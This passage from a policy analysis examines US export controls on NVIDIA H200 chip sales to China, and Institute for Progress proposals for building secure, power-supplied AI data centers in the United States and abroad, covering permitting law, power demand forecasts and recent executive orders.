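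That argument is convincing for 2026 but less so for the longer term, because it depends on the United States and its allies continuing to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Chatham House raises a different objection, predicting that controls will mostly fail because of leaky enforcement, and the smuggling estimates give this some support. Still, leaks of 4% are a stronger reason to improve enforcement than to sell the chips openly.

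The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, argued that the number of chips sold is what matters, and that selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips is very different from selling several million. This is probably the most useful way to view the decision, because the Institute for Progress scenarios describe unlimited sales, while the government set a limit.

### The January rule and US supply

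Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would permit H200 sales to China, and BIS issued the rule in January 2026. BIS reviews each license application separately. According to CNAS (2026), the rule caps total shipments of each chip to China at 50% of the number already bought for use in the United States. A 25% tariff also applies to the H200.

Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for those customers. The rule doesn't include a method for checking this. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) offers one that treats chips already in stock separately from new production. It also estimates that the cap could allow up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s.

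Selling existing stock of H200s to China might not hurt US customers. NVIDIA had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and its recorded sales of H100s and H200s had dropped from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying around $27,000 a chip, compared with US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, and some US customers might want H200s at the Chinese price. BIS would need NVIDIA's private order and pricing data to find out whether they do.

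Making new H200s, by contrast, requires advanced processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight of the same kind. Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 has about 2.25 times an H200's processing power, the United States would lose about 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gained. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory supply can't increase.

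NVIDIA had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March. It then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and reportedly used the capacity for its next generation of chips, which is fairly direct evidence of the trade-off. Later that month, CEO Jensen Huang said production for China would restart.

The supply test can't show whether a sale is wise, because an H200 from a warehouse adds as much to China's computing power as a new one, even if no American buyer wanted it.

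### What came out in November 2026

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on November 17. She also said NVIDIA was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

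If all of the $2.4 billion was for H200s at $27,000 each, NVIDIA sold about 89,000 that quarter. A full year at this rate would be about 360,000 chips, or 140,000 B300-equivalents. If smuggled chips are counted and performance is measured in 8-bit arithmetic, sales on this scale would reduce the US advantage from about 10 times to about 8 times, a much smaller change than in any of the unrestricted scenarios. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, so low demand probably didn't limit sales.

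Licensed sales to China were also a small part of NVIDIA's business. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that total revenue rose 103% in the quarter. If revenue a year earlier was close to the company's forecast of $54 billion, the licensed sales were about 2% of the total. NVIDIA didn't need the Chinese market in 2026, though American chip companies may need it someday.

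Kress had replaced Huang, who resigned on November 12. Media reports had described a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and said that she was a suspected Chinese government agent. The AP could not independently confirm the reports (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Megaspeed said it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously". The reports and the resignation don't establish that NVIDIA or Megaspeed broke export rules, or show how many chips smugglers have moved. NVIDIA's board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls, and the company's trade compliance staff will report directly to it.

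BIS issued its own rule that week, which restricts remote access and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. According to Morrison Foerster, sales to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters have to report them. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald had wanted more checks on buyers in all of these countries except Brazil.

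In early December the United States was still willing to license H200 sales, but NVIDIA wasn't shipping any. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and a ban on Blackwell sales to China. BIS should now get records of most legal shipments of advanced chips to the five countries through license applications and exporters' reports. These records contain much of the information a registry would need for those countries, but nobody is yet using them to select chips for random inspection.

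## Building secure AI data centers in the United States

Fist turned to expanding computing power in the United States when he moved to IFP in 2024. Export controls can slow a rival down, but they don't add computing power at home. At IFP he worked on the series *Compute in America* (2024), whose goals are to build AI data centers in the United States, power them with new energy technologies, and protect the models inside from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how data centers work. Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (October 2024) and *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook* (February 2025).

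### Why clusters would have to grow

The compute used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year for 15 years. Fist and Datta calculated that developers could sustain that growth for only about 18 months without bigger or faster clusters.

Until then, developers had partly avoided the problem by running their clusters for longer and using the chips more efficiently. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, but its cluster was only 6 times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips reached 33% of their peak speed instead of 20%.

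Neither method can go much further. Perfect use of the chips, which is practically impossible, would gain another factor of 2.5. Runs longer than about 14 months make little sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and algorithms would get a better result. Fourteen months is 4.4 times the length of GPT-4's run. Together the two methods gain at most a factor of 2.5 × 4.4 = 11, which fivefold annual growth would use up in ln 11 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.5 years.

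In 2024 companies were building clusters of about 100,000 chips. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters to have around a million chips by 2030 and to draw about 5 gigawatts (GW), as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. This matched a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a single supercomputer of up to 5 GW, possibly as early as 2028. But an H100 draws about 1.7 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so a million would need only about 1.7 GW. The forecast therefore implies either chips that draw much more power or more than a million of them.

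### 130 gigawatts against 30

Fist and Datta also compared five estimates of how much more power the world's AI data centers would need by 2030 for training and inference. The estimates ranged from 20 GW (Goldman Sachs) to 130 GW (their own, based on chip production). They expected US generation to grow by only 30 GW, much of it from solar and wind. They concluded that unless that changed, most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad.

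The 30 GW figure comes from a government outlook published in 2021, before the AI boom, and power companies build more when they expect more customers. The 130 GW figure is also questionable. Fist and Datta assume that chip shipments grow 50% a year from 4.8 million in 2023, and they say this gives about 40 million in 2030, but it gives 82 million. With their other assumptions, 40 million chips a year would add roughly 85 GW of demand and 82 million would add roughly 170 GW, both still far more than 30 GW.

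Two years later, the forecast for training looks too high, at least for one leading company. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so fivefold growth each year would put the largest runs of 2026 at about 2.6 × 10²⁷. But according to Kaplan, some of Anthropic's frontier models that year took fewer than 10²⁶. Other companies may have done much larger runs, but a developer evidently didn't need a 5 GW cluster to compete in 2026.

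The forecast for total power has been more accurate. The 6.89 million B300-equivalents that Khan and colleagues expected US chip companies to produce in 2026 would draw around 12 GW, at about 1.8 kilowatts each including cooling. The assumptions in the 2024 paper imply about 18 GW for chips produced in 2026. If US customers install their three-quarters of the chips in the United States, they need more than 9 GW of new power in one year, nearly twice the annual growth in US generation that Fist and Datta had forecast. A power shortage therefore doesn't seem to have driven most new capacity abroad.

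### Why AI companies will pay for constant power

AI companies can afford expensive electricity because their chips cost so much more. In the February 2025 paper, Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. They calculate the electricity for one chip as:

700 watts × 0.8 (average use) × 1.25 (overhead) × 8,760 hours × $0.09 per kilowatt-hour = $552 a year

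This is about 5% of the capital cost, but it is based only on the chip's own 700 watts. An H100's share of a full server's power is 1,275 watts. At that wattage, the bill is about $1,000, or 9% of the capital cost, which doesn't change the argument.

A chip that sits idle for a month wastes about $940 of capital. A company would do better to pay 50% more for electricity all year, or about $500 more per chip, than to wait a month for a cheaper supply. Solar panels without batteries would leave the chips idle every night, so Fist and Datta focus on "firm" power, which is available around the clock.

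The grid can't deliver firm power quickly. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and US companies built about 500 miles of new lines a year by the early 2020s, down from 4,000 in 2013. Fist and Datta therefore recommend generating power at the data center, which is known as "behind-the-meter" generation. Gas is the fastest option, since a company can build an efficient plant in as little as three years. But the turbine maker GE Vernova had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

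For the longer term, they prefer small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal, which uses drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock deep underground. A set of three geothermal wells might produce 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. The US oil industry drills far more than that in five years. But when they wrote, a leading pilot project was producing only 3.5 megawatts.

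### The cost of uncertainty

A lender can estimate the risks of a solar farm from thousands of earlier ones, but nobody can reliably predict when a new type of reactor will get its permits or what it will finally cost. Investors therefore demand a much higher return or don't invest. Fist and Datta call this the "cost of uncertainty".

One example is NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small reactor design. It had agreed to sell a group of Utah utilities 26% of a planned plant's output at $59 per megawatt-hour. After material prices and interest rates rose, NuScale asked them to buy 80% at $89. They refused, and the project collapsed.

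Even a gas plant can take 20 years to pay for itself, but the chips it powers last about four. Each time the chips' owner replaces them, they could move to a site with cheaper power and leave the plant without a customer. Fist and Datta argue that if the government wants private companies to build quickly, it should take on some of the risk through loans and faster permits.

### Special Compute Zones

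Fist and Datta want the government to ask for better security in return. They think AI companies spend too little on protecting their models from theft, because much of the harm would fall on the public and a company that slows down to improve security may fall behind its competitors.

They propose "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return the companies would have to protect their models against state-backed hackers. The 2024 CNAS proposal has a similar structure, exchanging market access for security features in chips.

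The zones could be on federal land, near nuclear plants, in areas suitable for geothermal power, or at retiring coal plants, which already have grid connections. Training clusters don't need to be near users, so they can go almost anywhere with enough power. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version under his name alone, Fist adds that concentrating on a few regions reduces the number of parties that have to agree and lets companies share the cost of electrical infrastructure.

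The October 2024 paper rates security on a scale from the research organization RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 might stop even their most determined attacks, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Fist and Datta recommend Level 4 for the next generation of clusters. They suggest starting with existing standards, such as the Defense Department's strictest certification for contractors, but admit that these weren't written for AI data centers and leave gaps. They also propose that the government screen staff, track equipment shipments and send its own hackers to test the defenses.

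IFP (2025) told the government in March 2025 that no AI training data center had yet reached Level 4, and proposed that the Defense Department build a pilot. This is a serious problem for the zones, because the government would be making permits conditional on a level of security that nobody had demonstrated. The offer also works only on companies that need federal help. Elon Musk's company xAI had already opened a data center in Tennessee using around 14 mobile gas turbines, and a company that can build this way has less reason to accept security rules in exchange for a permit.

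### The legal tools

The main legal obstacle is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. Building on federal land or with federal money can trigger a review. Opening federal land to data centers provides sites, but the reviews can add years of delay.

Fist and Datta's first remedy is the "categorical exclusion", which lets an agency skip a detailed review for a type of action that normally has little effect on the environment. They suggest exclusions for design work, site surveys and buying materials, so that federal loans could start paying for these before the full review is finished. The proposal is fairly modest, because more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used categorical exclusions in fiscal year 2022, and projects still have to obey laws on clean water and nuclear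 safety.

They also want to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense. Title I would let the government move data centers' orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue. This would help until manufacturers expand, but everyone else waiting for the same equipment would have to wait longer. Title III allows loans and purchase commitments, to which the government could attach security conditions.

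Title III also allows some lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and Fist and Datta suggest this might let the government waive environmental reviews or override local zoning. They concede that projects under the act have always required NEPA reviews. Such a waiver would probably lead to years of litigation, creating the kind of uncertainty they want to remove.

Some of their other legal arguments quickly became outdated. They cite two White House Council on Environmental Quality regulations, one on emergencies and one on classified projects. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in a rule that took effect in April 2025, leaving each agency to use its own procedures. Emergency reviews are still possible. In July 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) mentioned new emergency procedures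 for major mining projects.

They also rely on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, to argue that courts may limit remedies for NEPA violations when national security is involved. But that case was about whether the Navy had to publish a study that would reveal where it kept nuclear weapons, so it would be of little help to a publicly known commercial data center.

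A newer Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), helps them much more. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a NEPA review should cover, which makes ordinary reviews easier to defend in court and reduces the need for the riskier arguments.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden issued an order on AI data centers in January 2025, a few weeks before the second paper came out. Fist and Datta had three criticisms:

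- It opened federal land without a full plan for faster permits or any remedy for the turbine shortage.
- It required new clean power for the data centers, although gas would have to provide much of the supply in the near term.
- Its security requirements weren't strong enough to stop sophisticated thieves.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025 and issued his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, a fiftieth of the size Fist and Datta had in mind. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) the same month. The table compares the order and the plan's infrastructure chapter with what Fist and Datta wanted.

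| Proposal | Action Plan | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Yes | Yes, including military bases |
| New exclusions from environmental review | Yes | Yes |
| Federal financing | No | Yes, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Support for gas power | Gas not named | Yes, along with coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| Use of the Defense Production Act | No | No |
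| Protection against model theft as a condition of help | No | No |

The order goes further on financing than Fist and Datta's exclusions. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the funding doesn't trigger a NEPA review at all.

The overlap doesn't show that IFP influenced either document. Neither the order nor the plan's infrastructure chapter credits IFP, and many others also wanted faster permits.

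The biggest difference is in security. The Action Plan calls for new standards for military and intelligence data centers that can resist the most capable states, which resembles IFP's proposed pilot. It also bars foreign adversaries' technology from AI infrastructure and tells agencies to work with AI companies on security. But private companies can get land, money or faster permits without having to protect their models better. Trump's order also removed Biden's security requirements, which Fist and Datta had considered too weak. By giving companies these benefits without security conditions, the administration lost much of the leverage that the zones depended on.

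### Environmental and local opposition

Environmental groups objected to the Action Plan's exclusions from NEPA and its use of federal land. Another main concern, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules*, was a proposed nationwide water permit that would let companies build data centers without first telling the public how the centers would affect local water.

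Fist and Datta answer this kind of criticism by arguing that NEPA only sets a procedure, so an excluded project must still meet the limits in other environmental laws. They also see gas as a temporary solution that carbon capture could make cleaner and that geothermal and nuclear power could later replace. Their answer is a reasonable defense of exclusions for design work and surveys, but it doesn't cover their more aggressive proposals, which include a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act and keeping some environmental reviews secret. They write that secrecy would make it harder for opponents to sue.

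Local opposition is a separate obstacle. Fist and Datta write that communities often resist new energy projects because they worry about property values or the environment. Their October 2024 paper mentions a transmission line from Kansas to Indiana that needed approval from 1,700 landowners, many of whom were still holding out more than a decade after the line was proposed. Electricity customers also object to data centers buying power directly from existing plants, which they say raises costs for everyone else on the grid.

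On-site power deals with only some of this. A data center with its own new power plant takes less electricity from its neighbors, so it should have less effect on their bills. But if the plant burns gas, the neighbors get the pollution. Fist and Datta recommended federal land partly because local governments have less control there. Remote sites would also bother fewer people. Using federal authority to override a town that doesn't want a data center would be much harder to defend.

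### Data centers abroad

Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI on the same day as the data center order. The resulting American AI Exports Program supports "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, models, software and security. Janet Egan of CNAS described this in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025) as a marked change from Biden's focus on restricting exports.

The Institute for Progress lists its response, *America's AI Exports Program* (March 2026), under Fist's name. The 2024 paper treated American investment in foreign data centers as a warning sign. The two are compatible if the largest training clusters stay in the United States while inference happens closer to foreign users, a division that Fist and Datta had already described. The division is imperfect, because a large enough foreign site can also train models, and any site that runs a model holds a copy that somebody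 could steal.

The 2026 paper therefore recommends that American companies operate the data centers themselves in countries that aren't close allies, so that they keep control of the chips. IFP wants foreign buyers who get direct access to large numbers of chips to accept BIS audits and limits on moving or reselling the hardware. It also wants location verification in smuggling hotspots.

IFP also warns against building data centers that are too large. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data center in Kenya with a planned capacity of 1 GW. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there weren't enough customers. IFP suggests starting with smaller sites, or serving a country from nearby data centers, and expanding as demand grows. Public money is also limited. The two main US agencies for financing exports and overseas investment have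 about $305 billion for all their projects over six years, while the largest US cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

Two weeks after the paper came out, the Department of Commerce (2026) called for proposals from groups of companies, keeping the group requirement that IFP had wanted to drop for all-American bids. Kim (2026) reported in *US to Seek 'Full-Stack' AI Export Package Proposals From April 1* that approved groups may get priority for federal credit and export licenses. According to the Action Plan, as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, these deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The administration therefore planned to make security a condition of government help abroad, but not at home.

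IFP had also warned that new export controls might disrupt the program. The license requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 cover Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, all of which IFP had suggested for early deals. Because of the exemption for US companies, an American cloud provider can now probably open a data center in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can buy the same chips.
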